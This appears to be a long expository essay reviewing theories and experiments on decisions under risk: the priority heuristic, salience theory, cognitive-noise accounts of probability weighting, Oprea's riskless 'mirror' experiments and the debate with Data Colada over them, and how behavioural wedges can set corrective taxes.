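Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a 45% chance of 6,000 and a 90% chance of 3,000. The worst payoff is nothing in both lotteries, so the first step doesn't decide. The chances of getting nothing are 55% and 10%, a difference of 45 points, so a person using the heuristic takes the 3,000, as 86% of people did. When the chances of winning are cut to 0.1% and 0.2%, the chances of getting nothing are 99.9% and 99.8%. These are too close to matter, so the person goes on to the third step and takes the 6,000, as 73% did. The heuristic reproduces the common ratio effect without a utility function or decision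 weights.

The heuristic also picks the majority choice in all of the single-stage 1979 problems. Berg and Gigerenzer rely most on a comparison using 100 other pairs of lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory matched 99% of the majority choices when its five parameters were fitted to those same choices. With the parameters fixed at their 1992 values, it predicted 75%. The heuristic, which has no parameters to fit, predicted 85%.

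The drop from 99% to 75% is only a weak reason to prefer the heuristic, because the 1992 values came from a small group of students answering different questions. A fairer test would fit prospect theory to some of the new choices and use it to predict the others. Testing against majority choices also favours a rule that gives everyone the same answer, even though the heuristic can't explain why 14% of people preferred the 45% chance of 6,000.

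The priority heuristic predicts choices badly in some simple problems. The median student in 1992 valued a 90% chance of $50 at $37, so she would choose it over a sure $25. The heuristic predicts that she would take the $25, because it compares the worst payoffs first, $25 and $0, and stops there if they differ by at least $5. It also predicts that she would take a sure $6 over a 10% chance of $50, which the median student valued at $9. In Birnbaum's choice between two lotteries with three payoffs each, the heuristic favours lottery A, which has the smaller chance of the lowest payoff, $12, and the larger chance of the highest, $96, but most people chose lottery B.

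The heuristic's supporters say that people don't use it when the choice is easy, and that they pick the better lottery if it dominates the other or has at least twice the expected value. This exception doesn't help with any of the three cases above. It also makes the heuristic less realistic, since a person would have to work out both expected values to know whether she may ignore them.

### Contrasts and comparisons

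Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published salience theory in 2012. It keeps the weighted average but explains the weights by attention. A person compares what the two options would pay in each possible case and gives extra weight to the case where the payoffs contrast most. One measure of contrast is the difference between the two payoffs divided by the total of both payoffs and a small constant, such as 0.1.

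In the choice between a 0.1% chance of 5,000 and a sure 5, winning stands out more than losing, because the contrast is 0.998 if the lottery wins (5,000 against 5) and 0.980 if it loses (nothing against 5). If the person reduces the weight on the less striking outcome to 70% of its probability and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, the chance of winning counts as 0.14%. The lottery is then worth about 7.1 to her, so she takes it over the sure 5. With an 80% chance of 4,000 against a sure 3,000, losing stands out more. The 80% counts as about 74% and the lottery is worth 2,947, so she takes the sure amount.

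So the weight on a chance depends on the alternative, which a fixed weighting function rules out. This fits the finding from the large choice datasets that predictions improve when the formula for valuing a lottery can also depend on the other lottery.

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling, a theory with no value function. It holds that people judge an amount by how many of the amounts that come to mind are smaller. If Ann thinks of $2, $5, $8, $12 and $40, then $10 exceeds three of them and $20 exceeds four. Doubling the amount raises its rank by only one because she remembers more small sums than large ones. Her choices look as if she had a concave value function, but the shape comes from the comparisons. Walasek and Stewart tested this idea in experiments with different ranges of gains and losses.

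### Watching people choose

Researchers can't tell from choices alone which steps people take, so some record what people look at. Prospect theory, taken literally, requires people to combine each payoff with its probability, whereas the priority heuristic has them compare the two lotteries one feature at a time, often stopping before they have compared every feature. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested the heuristic this way in 2008 and found that participants often moved between a payoff and its own probability, which the heuristic doesn't predict.

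In 2013 Yin Su and colleagues compared people's eye movements in ordinary risky choices with those of people told to weight the outcomes and add them up. The patterns were similar when people imagined playing the lottery many times but differed when it would be played only once, which suggests that people may not calculate expected values for a single play.

In 2018, Thorsten Pachur and colleagues tested whether prospect theory's parameters reflect attention by recording how much people looked at each payoff and probability before choosing. People whose choices implied more loss aversion looked relatively more at losses, and people who looked less at probabilities had more strongly curved probability weighting functions. In a second experiment, the researchers steered people's attention, and estimated loss aversion was higher when they steered it towards losses than towards gains.

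This is some of the best evidence for a middle position, that λ can track something real about how a person decides even if nobody computes it. It also means that a λ estimated in one display may partly reflect the display.

### Noisy perception of money

The most developed rival account starts from how people judge quantities. Someone who glances at a cloud of dots can estimate how many there are, but her errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. She also tends to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. This is sensible, because if her impression is unreliable, she should adjust it towards the number she would typically see.

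Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, apply the same idea to money. A person sees an amount X, but when she makes an intuitive judgement she has access only to log X plus random noise with variance ν². She expects the logarithms of the amounts in such problems to be normally distributed with variance σ². Her best estimate of X then moves in proportion to X^β rather than X, where

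β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

With no noise, β is 1 and she responds fully to the amount. As noise increases relative to the spread she expects, β falls.

Suppose she chooses between a sure amount C and a chance p of X, and wants only the highest expected payoff. She takes the lottery more often than not when p·X^β is greater than C^β. She is therefore indifferent at

X = C·(1/p)^(1/β).

For an even chance with no noise, X is exactly twice C. Noise raises X above twice C, so she looks risk averse even though she does not dislike risk.

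Khaw and colleagues illustrate this with a participant in Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee's 1951 experiment, who repeatedly chose between 5 cents and an even chance of a larger sum. He was indifferent when the larger sum was about 10.7 cents. With ν = 0.07 and σ = 0.26, β is 0.93 and the formula gives about 10.5 cents.

Because the formula depends only on the ratio of the amounts, the same person would need about $10,500 to give up a sure $5,000. She is therefore moderately cautious at both small and large stakes, and the model avoids the absurd results that Rabin derived from expected utility over wealth. The model also predicts the reversal for losses without an extra assumption. She underestimates the larger loss relative to the smaller one, so she gambles to avoid a sure loss.

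In their experiment, 20 students at Columbia University each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a lottery with a 58% chance of paying up to four times as much. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students wouldn't solve the problems by arithmetic. How often students took the lottery depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts, though less so at $31.40. The model also predicted choices better than versions of expected utility that had the same number of parameters and added noise at the end.

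A more distinctive prediction is that people whose choices are more random should also be more risk averse, since the same noise produces both. The students showed this pattern. Garcia and colleagues found it again, and their evidence is more convincing because they also used a separate task to measure how imprecisely each person judged numbers. Any other explanation would have to account for why people who are worse at judging numbers are more risk averse.

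Khaw and colleagues accept the obvious objection that nobody misreads "$22.20". They say that their participants could repeat the amounts correctly and would always take $22 over $20. But they cite evidence that the brain also holds a rough sense of a number's size, separate from its digits, and they suppose that people rely on this when the exact calculation is a nuisance. That is plausible for a 58% chance of $26.40, but less so for large sums that people think about for weeks. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that, with real money, people became more risk averse as the stakes rose into the hundreds of dollars, so something besides this kind of noise must influence choices at those stakes.

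Shrinking should affect stated prices differently from choices. In a choice, the person shrinks both amounts, so the overall scale cancels out, whereas in naming a price she shrinks only the prize. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) develops a model in which the size of the stakes matters more for stated values than for choices. When Khaw and colleagues asked people what they would pay for lotteries, the logarithm of the price rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize, and whether people looked risk averse or risk seeking depended on the stakes. The model gives one reason for choices and valuations to disagree even if preferences stay the same between the two tasks.

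### From noisy odds to probability weights

The 58% chance never changed in the Columbia experiment, so it can't tell us about probability weighting. But the same argument works for probabilities, with log-odds in place of log amounts. The log-odds of a chance p are

L = ln[p / (1 − p)],

which is zero for an even chance, negative for smaller chances and positive for larger ones.

Suppose a person has only a noisy impression of the log-odds, s = L + noise, where the noise is normal with variance ν². Before looking, she expects log-odds to be normally distributed around some typical value L₀ with variance σ². The most plausible value of L is the one that minimises

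(s − L)²/ν² + (L − L₀)²/σ².

The first term penalises values far from her impression, and the second penalises values far from what she expected. Setting the derivative to zero gives (s − L)/ν² = (L − L₀)/σ², and solving for L gives her estimate:

estimate = β·s + (1 − β)·L₀, with β = σ²/(σ² + ν²) as before.

The noise averages out to zero, so her typical estimate is β·L + (1 − β)·L₀. To turn this back into a probability w, write p₀ for the probability whose log-odds are L₀ and take exponentials:

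w/(1 − w) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)]^(1−β) · [p/(1 − p)]^β.

This is the two-parameter weighting function that Imai and colleagues used. Here the likelihood sensitivity γ is β, the reliability of her impression. The parameter δ is the first factor, which depends on the chance she assumes is typical.

If the typical chance is one half, the first factor is 1. A 10% chance has odds of 1/9, and raising these to the power of 0.68, the average sensitivity from their meta-analysis, gives about 0.224. Then w = 0.224/1.224, or 18.3%. The 1992 weighting function gives 18.6% for the same chance.

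The agreement is less good higher up the scale.

| Stated chance | Sensitivity 0.68, typical chance 50% | Sensitivity 0.54, typical chance 35% | 1992 weighting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.3% | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 81.7% | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With a typical chance of one half, the person treats an even chance correctly, whereas the 1992 students underweighted it. Lowering the typical chance to 35% and the sensitivity to 0.54 makes all three figures match the students'. But these two values were chosen to produce that match, and the 1992 function has only one parameter, so the third column shows only that the account can produce the shape.

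The derivation explains why people might weight probabilities, but it can't show that they do so for this reason. A person with a fixed taste for long shots and a person with a noisy sense of probability can have the same w, so a researcher who fits the formula to their average answers will get the same γ for both.

Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, show that this kind of distortion can survive even when the noise averages out completely. Suppose someone registers payoffs on a square-root scale and faces an even chance of $4 or $100. If she keeps the two outcomes apart, she reads the impressions 2 and 10 correctly as $4 and $100, and values the lottery at $52. If she lumps them together, she averages the impressions before converting them back to dollars. The average is 6, which she reads as $36, so she looks risk averse. In their model, people who understand a risk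 better keep more of its outcomes apart, so experience should bring them closer to risk neutral.

Netzer and colleagues also ask what kind of perception would have served people best. Precision matters most when two options are nearly equal in value, because otherwise the choice is easy. They find that people choose better when they perceive common payoffs more precisely than extreme ones, and think about unlikely outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Both patterns resemble features of prospect theory. This shows that such perception could be useful, but it doesn't establish that it evolved for this reason.

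### Asking people how unsure they are

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) directly tested the link between noise and probability weighting. They asked 500 people online for their certainty equivalents for lotteries with a prize of $15 to $25. After each answer, participants stated as a percentage how certain they were that the lottery was really worth that much to them, give or take 50 cents. Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty as 100% minus this percentage, and it was above zero in 83% of answers.

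Their model is a simple average. If a* is the answer a person would give without noise and d is the answer she would give without thinking, her typical answer is

λ·a* + (1 − λ)·d.

Here λ is the weight on careful thought, not loss aversion. The noisier a person's thinking, the lower λ is. More uncertain people should therefore value unlikely prizes more and likely ones less. The table applies Enke and Graeber's estimated regression to a $25 prize.

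| | 10% chance of $25 | 90% chance of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive uncertainty 0% | $6.75 | $21.35 |
| Cognitive uncertainty 50% | $9.05 | $16.95 |
| Expected value | $2.50 | $22.50 |

An extra dollar of expected value raised the average answer by 73 cents among people who reported no uncertainty, but by only about 40 cents at 50% uncertainty. An earlier experiment with 700 people found that uncertainty also weakened the response to expected value for losses, so uncertainty predicts the whole fourfold pattern.

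Among people who felt certain, the median answer showed essentially no probability weighting, but the average did, as the $6.75 indicates. So either some people give noisy answers without knowing it, or noise doesn't fully explain the weighting.

This correlation could also arise because people who distort probabilities more happen to feel less sure. Enke and Graeber therefore made some lotteries harder to evaluate. In one treatment, they replaced the probability with a calculation, such as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11)% for 10%. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 45%, and answers became much less sensitive to the true probability. In another, the computer first drew the probability at random from a narrow range around the original, which doesn't change the overall chance of winning. Uncertainty rose by 23%, and sensitivity fell again.

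If likelihood sensitivity were a fixed trait, the arithmetic should have made no difference to anyone who did the sum. But some people probably didn't do it. They may have guessed the probability instead, and guesses naturally fall closer to the middle. The second treatment avoids this problem because it requires no sum. Some people may dislike lotteries with an extra stage, but that alone would lower their answers at every probability and couldn't raise them for unlikely prizes. Together, the treatments make a good case that difficulty can cause something that looks like probability weighting. They are weaker evidence of how much of the weighting of a plain 10% comes from difficulty.

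The measure also has limits. When people saw the same lottery twice, their answers to the certainty question were fairly stable (a correlation of 0.70) but only loosely related to how much their valuations changed (0.27). Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) that, without further assumptions, confidence, consistency and actual understanding need not rise and fall together. Enke and Graeber also point out that their formula fits equally well if a person thinks carefully with probability λ and otherwise answers at random. This doesn't affect predictions of average answers, but it would mean that the person has an accurate view of each lottery and sometimes doesn't use it, rather than a biased view of every lottery.

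### Telling a taste from a misperception

If a set of choices could reflect either a fixed taste for long shots or a misperception caused by noise, a researcher has to vary the noise while keeping the payoffs and probabilities the same. Choices that change with the noise would point to misperception, because a fixed taste should produce the same choices throughout.

The size of the change can be calculated from the formula for β. At a sensitivity of 0.68, the standard deviation of the noise is about 69% of the spread the person expects. If the noise were halved, β would rise to 0.89 and she would treat a 10% chance as 12.3%. If it doubled, β would fall to 0.35 and she would treat the same chance as 31.8%. With a fixed weighting function, she would treat it as 18.3% at all three noise levels.

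Changes in how choices are presented have produced some large effects. Bohren, Hascher and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty*, compared people who saw all of an asset's possible returns at once with people who saw the same returns one after another. People who saw the returns together tended to choose assets that usually did badly but occasionally did very well, while those who saw them in sequence tended to avoid such assets, a difference of 40 percentage points. When the researchers manipulated attention and memory, the difference disappeared and could even reverse. A weighting function estimated from only one of these formats would therefore reflect the format as well as the person.

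The range of amounts also matters, but here the theory's prediction is less clear-cut. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that choices between lotteries became less random when the payoffs in the experiment varied less. People also became better at telling which of two numbers was larger. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed taste plus a fixed amount of error, but they don't follow from the simplest noise model either. If ν stays the same while the expected spread σ shrinks, β falls and people should become more risk averse, with no change in how random their choices are at a given distance from indifference. The model can explain the results only if the noise also shrinks as the range narrows.

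A model in which both the noise and the expectations can adjust risks becoming another formula flexible enough to fit anything, which was Berg and Gigerenzer's original complaint. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the noise in a separate task, as Garcia and colleagues did with their number task, and using that measurement to predict the lottery choices.

A correction that changes with circumstances may still reflect tastes rather than misperception, because tastes can depend on circumstances too. Someone may reasonably dislike a lottery she finds hard to follow, for example. Enke favours cognitive explanations but also thinks many departures from the standard model reflect genuine preferences. A sharper test would keep the difficult sums but remove the risk, so that attitudes to risk couldn't affect the answer.

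## Experiments that remove the risk and keep the complexity

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, ran such a test. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes of money. Ann's ticket becomes 10 boxes with $25 and 90 empty ones, and she receives the contents of one box picked at random. Oprea then kept the boxes the same but changed the payment rule, so that she receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $250/100 = $2.50. He calls this version the deterministic mirror of the lottery.

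The lottery has no single correct price, because people can reasonably like or dislike risk, but the mirror always pays $2.50, however awkwardly it is described. Valuing the mirror at any other amount can only lose money. If Ann values it at $5.50, she will refuse a sure $5 and get $2.50 instead, a choice that neither a taste for risk nor a fear of loss can justify.

A person's two answers help to show where her correction comes from. Suppose Ann values the lottery at $3.70, $1.20 above its expected value. If she values the mirror at $2.50, she can evidently work out what the boxes are worth on average, so the $1.20 has something to do with the risk. If she values the mirror at $3.70 as well, trouble combining the boxes could explain the whole correction.

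### Misjudging certain money

In the main experiment, 184 online participants used price lists with steps of $1 to value lotteries with a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25, and the mirrors of the same lotteries. Some participants, chosen at random, began with the lotteries, and the others began with the mirrors.

The lotteries and their mirrors both produced the usual fourfold pattern. On average, people overvalued the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 and undervalued the mirror of a 90% chance, and they did the reverse for losses. Overall, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

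Two further tasks measured loss aversion by asking people how large a prize they would need to accept an even chance of winning it or losing a fixed amount, which was $10 in one task and $15 in the other. In the mirror of the $10 task, half the boxes contain the prize and half contain −$10, so a prize of $14 means a sure gain of $2. Someone who insists on a prize of $15, as a λ of 1.5 would imply, turns down that gain. Many people made choices like this, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

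People who departed further in the direction of prospect theory in lotteries tended to do so in mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62 between their average departures in the two. By Oprea's classification, 82% of people showed the pattern in mirrors. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what everyone would do if the pattern came entirely from attitudes to risk.

Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because the results barely changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. He suspects that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough guess. People who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers or did badly on a short reasoning test showed the pattern more strongly in both lotteries and mirrors.

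Participants also had little reason to try harder. Only a fifth of them received a bonus, which depended on one row of one list. With 28 lists of about 25 rows each, valuing the $2.50 mirror at $5.50 would cost Ann about a tenth of a cent on average. Oprea ran another version with 113 students, more training and five times the incentives. The fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

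Oprea concluded that probability weighting and loss aversion in such experiments are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value. On his account, people may still have tastes for risk, but their valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal those tastes reliably.

### Confusion or carelessness

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on the research blog Data Colada. They think the experiment confused participants. Before the valuations, they had answered questions about 50 boxes with $16 and 50 empty boxes. For each of four amounts, participants had to say whether the chance of receiving it was 0%, 50% or 100%. The correct answers are as follows.

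| Amount | Lottery | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 50% | 0% |
| $8 | 0% | 100% |
| $4 | 0% | 0% |
| $0 | 50% | 0% |

Three quarters of the participants got at least one of these eight questions wrong. Later, 21% of participants violated dominance, for instance by valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who had answered all eight questions correctly, 12.4% violated dominance.

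Among the quarter of participants who made no errors on the questions, median valuations of the mirrors matched expected value, but median valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory.

Simonsohn suggests that everyone else may have either mistaken the mirrors for lotteries or answered carelessly. Careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern.

Carelessness could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors. Suppose three quarters of people value mirrors correctly but depart from expected value by $2 in lotteries because of their tastes for risk. The other quarter are careless and depart by $6 in both. The correlation across people is then perfect, even though mistakes don't affect how the careful majority value lotteries.

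In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that he used the questions to teach people, not to test them. Anyone who answered wrongly had to try again until they got it right, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% of people consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about a lottery. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the last question asks for the chance of receiving nothing, and people who have just learned that $8 is certain can answer it without being able to apply the rule to new boxes.

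His better argument is about which participants show the pattern. If people mistook mirrors for lotteries, those who made more errors on the questions should depart further from expected value in mirrors but not in lotteries. Their departures were larger in both, by a similar amount, which careless answering would produce but confusion about the payment rule would not.

Simonsohn calls carelessness measurement error, but Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says that he designed the mirrors to measure exactly this kind of behaviour, so he doesn't regard it as a rival explanation. They largely agree about what the less attentive participants were doing and mainly disagree about whether people in other experiments do it just as much.

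The dominance violations support the critics on this point. Someone who answers at random will put a 10% chance and a 90% chance in the wrong order about half the time. A violation rate of 3% therefore suggests that up to about 6% of people answered at random, and a rate of 21% suggests up to about 42%. Their answers would raise the mean valuation of a 10% chance of $25 by up to 60 cents in the first case and up to $4.20 in the second. In his reply, Oprea postponed the comparison with earlier studies because he wanted to look at a wider selection of them.

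### Mean or median

Oprea also objects that the critics' result depends on the median, which he calls a "knife's edge" statistic because a small change in people's answers could move it away from expected value. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuations of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory in every task he examined, and about three quarters of the individual departures went in that direction. Their valuations of lotteries and mirrors were also about as strongly correlated as in the full sample.

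Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, replies that the medians are stable. When he resampled the data 150 times, the median for most mirrors never changed. Oprea's graph pooled all the tasks, including the loss-aversion tasks, where the price list for losing $10 didn't allow an answer at expected value. Simonsohn adds that hardly anyone answers close to the mean. For the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, only about 3% of people did.

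Their findings are compatible. Suppose 100 people value this mirror, and 60 say $2.50, 30 say $8.50 and 10 say $0.50. The median is $2.50, the mean is $4.10, and three quarters of the errors are too high. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, accepts that the median is a fine statistic for some questions but objects that it hides the direction of the errors in these data.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the scale leaves more room for error on one side. If people picked amounts between $0 and $25 at random, 90% of answers would be too high for a 10% chance and 75% would be too high for a 25% chance. Across Oprea's eight fourfold-pattern tasks, about 83% of random answers would err in the direction prospect theory predicts. He reports three quarters, which is no higher, so the result isn't evidence of any particular shortcut beyond careless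 answering.

Whether the mean or the median is more useful depends on the question. A researcher who fits a weighting function to average valuations should worry about the mean, because a minority's errors will distort her estimates. The median and a simple count of people are more useful for explaining why a typical person departs from expected value. In the lotteries, most people who made no errors were risk seeking for the unlikely gain and risk averse for likelier ones, but they didn't treat the mirrors this way, so difficulty with averaging boxes can't easily explain how they valued the lotteries.

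But these people are an unusually careful quarter of the sample. When Oprea pooled the tasks for people who had made only one or two errors, even the median departure in mirrors was in the direction prospect theory predicts. The critics' data also included 186 people from an earlier run that Oprea later redid because of a mistake in the instructions.

One possible compromise, which Banki and colleagues also tried, is to subtract each person's departure in the mirrors from their departure in the lotteries. Oprea points out that the remainder is very small compared with the original departures. Simonsohn emphasises that people who made no errors still show the pattern of prospect theory.

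But the difference between people's valuations of a lottery and its riskless mirror measures their tastes only if the two are equally hard to value. In 2019, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa compared risky and riskless versions of a bidding task and found that overbidding was 20 percentage points less common without the risk. If risk makes lotteries harder to value in the same way, part of the difference between lottery and mirror valuations is also error.

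### Whether mirrors count against prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can misvalue riskless payments in this way, but he thinks the finding supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky modelled their value function on ordinary perception, which has nothing to do with risk, so they would have expected similar errors in riskless choices. They also didn't regard the pattern as rational, since they wrote that the departures they described must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

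Wakker traces much of the dispute to the word "preference". Economists usually apply it to whatever a person chooses, even if she chooses badly, while Oprea uses it only for the ranking that reflects her welfare. Probability weighting can be a risk preference in the usual sense even if people do something similar with riskless mirrors. The claim that weighting isn't a true preference in Oprea's sense repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said in 1979.

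Oprea has since said that he isn't trying to replace prospect theory. He sees his experiment as evidence for one of two long-standing interpretations of the theory, that it describes the shortcuts people use when valuing lotteries rather than their considered tastes. The shortcuts may extend well beyond risk. With Enke and Graeber, he has applied the same method to choices about waiting, removing the delay instead of the risk. They attribute much of people's apparent impatience to complexity too.

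Wakker is right about the 1979 paper, so the mirrors don't refute its psychology. But the formula alone doesn't predict the results in mirrors. A sure $2.50 has no probabilities to distort, and prospect theory values it at exactly $2.50. To predict the errors, we must also assume that people react to "10 boxes out of 100" in much the same way whatever the payment rule. Wakker expects the pattern to appear in mirrors given the right incentives, participants, instructions and level of complexity. Unless someone specifies these in advance, a failure to find the pattern can't count against his prediction.

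### Choices instead of valuations

Wu ran a new experiment using binary choices, because careless answers push these towards an even split and can't produce the fourfold pattern. In the results that Data Colada highlights, people were more willing to take a risk for an unlikely gain than for a likely one, but their choices showed no such difference for the mirrors. Only about half chose the lottery with a 10% chance, so the results are better evidence that people treat lotteries differently from mirrors than that they seek risk when gains are unlikely.

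Ferdinand Vieider found the opposite. According to Oprea, people in Vieider's experiment made nearly identical binary choices over lotteries and mirrors. Few of them violated dominance, so it is hard to blame their answers on general confusion.

The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, gave 1,200 people choices in a format adapted from Oprea's, and 75% again made an error on the comprehension questions. In the riskless choices, people picked the option that looked safer 60% of the time, whereas someone maximising their earnings would have picked it 50% of the time. With clearer instructions and a reminder that there was no risk, the figure fell to 53%. In real lotteries, people picked the safer option 78% of the time without the reminder and 76% with it.

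The reminder removed most of the apparent caution but few of the mistakes. People who saw it chose the worse riskless option 27% of the time, compared with 31% without it. Some people who look risk averse about riskless payments probably think the payments involve risk. But the experiment measured caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect, so it doesn't show whether a reminder would also remove the fourfold pattern from valuations.

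### Errors that a mirror can't reveal

The mirror experiments show that people can produce the fourfold pattern in their valuations without any risk, and that averages from experiments like Oprea's contain a good deal of error. They don't identify the mental process behind the pattern, since random answers, a pull towards the middle and a noisy sense of proportion would all produce similar departures from expected value.

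We also cannot assume that behaviour that appears only in lotteries reflects taste. Ann can value the mirror just by dividing $250 by 100. For the lottery, the same calculation gives only the average payout, $2.50, and she still has to decide how much the risk matters to her. If she finds that difficult and guesses, she may value the mirror correctly and still make a mistake about the lottery.

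## Turning the correction into a tax or a welfare estimate

If people misjudge what something is worth to them, a tax or subsidy might leave them better off. To choose its size, a government must know how large the mistake is in money, but it may not need to know the psychology behind it. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon build a general method on this idea in *A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance* (2012).

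### One number for many mistakes

In the standard model, a person buys something if its benefit to her, b, exceeds its price, p. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, note that economists can then often work out a policy's effect on welfare from a few statistics, such as how much demand falls when the price rises. Mullainathan and colleagues change the rule to

b + e > p.

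The new term, e, is the behavioural wedge. It is the difference, in money, between the value she acts as if the good has and its actual value to her. Very different mistakes can produce the same wedge.

| Cause | Wedge | Example with a wedge of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | (1 − β) × later costs, where β is the weight she gives them | A snack will do $8 of harm to her health later, and she counts only half of it |
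| Inattention to a tax | (1 − θ) × tax, where θ is the share she notices | She notices a fifth of a $5 tax |
| False belief | Believed benefit − true benefit | She would pay $10 for a herbal remedy that is worth $6 to her |

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin named the two sides of this gap in 1997. Decision utility is what a person's choices maximise (here b + e − p), and experienced utility is how well off she ends up (b − p). The method assumes that a true b exists.

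Not every behavioural correction is a wedge. Mullainathan and colleagues leave loss aversion out of the wedge when the loss really feels bad, as it might for a job seeker whose new wage is below her old one. That feeling is part of b, so a λ above 1 doesn't by itself justify a tax. Ann's $3.70 valuation of her lottery ticket contains a wedge of $1.20 if the ticket is worth its expected value to her, but there may be no wedge if she enjoys long shots.

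### The tax that offsets the average wedge

Suppose a good costs p₀ to make and sells at cost plus a tax t. A person at the margin of buying, who would stop if the price rose by a cent, has

b + e = p₀ + t.

Her true benefit is therefore p₀ + t − e. Since the good costs p₀ to make, her purchase creates a net benefit of t − e, which is a loss if her wedge is larger than the tax. Raising the tax slightly makes the marginal buyers stop, and the gain is

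(number who stop) × (their average e − t).

The government should keep raising the tax as long as this is positive, so the best tax is

t = average e among marginal buyers.

This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, including the government, and that nobody else is affected. If each purchase harms other people, the tax must include that harm too. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a seller's markup has to be subtracted from the tax, because it already discourages buying.

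The wedge can also be negative, and ignoring it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a blood-pressure drug costs $30 to supply and patients pay $10. In the standard analysis, a patient who stops taking it when the charge rises to $11 values it at only about $10, so society saves roughly $20. But if she undervalues the drug by $40 because she has no symptoms, its true benefit is about $50 and society loses $20. Mullainathan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Goldman and colleagues, in which a $10 higher charge for cholesterol drugs reduced use by similar amounts among high-risk and much lower-risk patients. If patients judged the drugs by their medical benefit, we would expect high-risk patients to cut back less.

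### What the average leaves out

Suppose half of the marginal buyers of a snack overvalue it by $4 and the other half value it correctly. The average wedge is $2, so the best single tax is $2. Because this is too low for the first half and too high for the second, some people who overvalue the snack still buy it when it is worth less to them than it costs to make, and some who value it correctly skip it when it is worth more.

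We can add up the losses if we assume that a one-dollar change in price changes the number of buyers in each half by 10. If a group's valuation is off by d dollars after the tax, 10d people choose wrongly and lose an average of d/2 dollars each, for a total of 5d² dollars.

| Policy | Loss, biased half | Loss, unbiased half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| $2 tax | $20 | $20 | $40 |
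| $4 tax | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Information that fully corrects the biased half | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Now suppose instead that everyone overvalues the snack by $2. The best tax is again $2 and it again saves $40, but this time it removes the whole loss. A researcher who knows only the average wedge would recommend the right tax in both cases and correctly predict what it saves. She couldn't tell whether another $40 of losses remained, or whether information would do better than the tax. If D is the number of buyers who leave for each extra dollar, the total loss is

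½ × D × [(average wedge − t)² + variance of the wedge],

and a single tax can only reduce the first part.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed that the best tax on goods that tempt people with poor self-control is above zero, even if few people are biased. In the example, a 10-cent tax saves the biased half $3.95 and costs the unbiased half only 5 cents in total, because the few unbiased people who stop buying were almost indifferent about buying.

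The average must also cover only marginal buyers, who can differ a lot from the population. If the biased half respond to prices only a third as much as the others, three in four marginal buyers are unbiased and the best tax falls to $1. Mullainathan and colleagues point out that the best tax can fall as the bias grows, because strongly biased people may buy at almost any price.

### Comparing a hidden tax with a visible one

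Setting such a tax requires measuring e. One way is to compare people's usual choices with those they make in a situation where they choose well. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, applied this method to sales tax, which most American shops add only at the till.

For three weeks in 2006, Chetty, Looney and Kroft added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. The tax was 7.375%. Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6% compared with other toiletries in the store and with two other stores. The researchers estimated that a 1% price rise reduces sales by 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have reduced them by about 11.7%. The tags reduced sales by 65% of that amount, which implies that shoppers normally notice only 35% of the tax (θ = 0.35). On a $10 item, the tax is 74 cents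 and the wedge, the part shoppers miss, is 48 cents.

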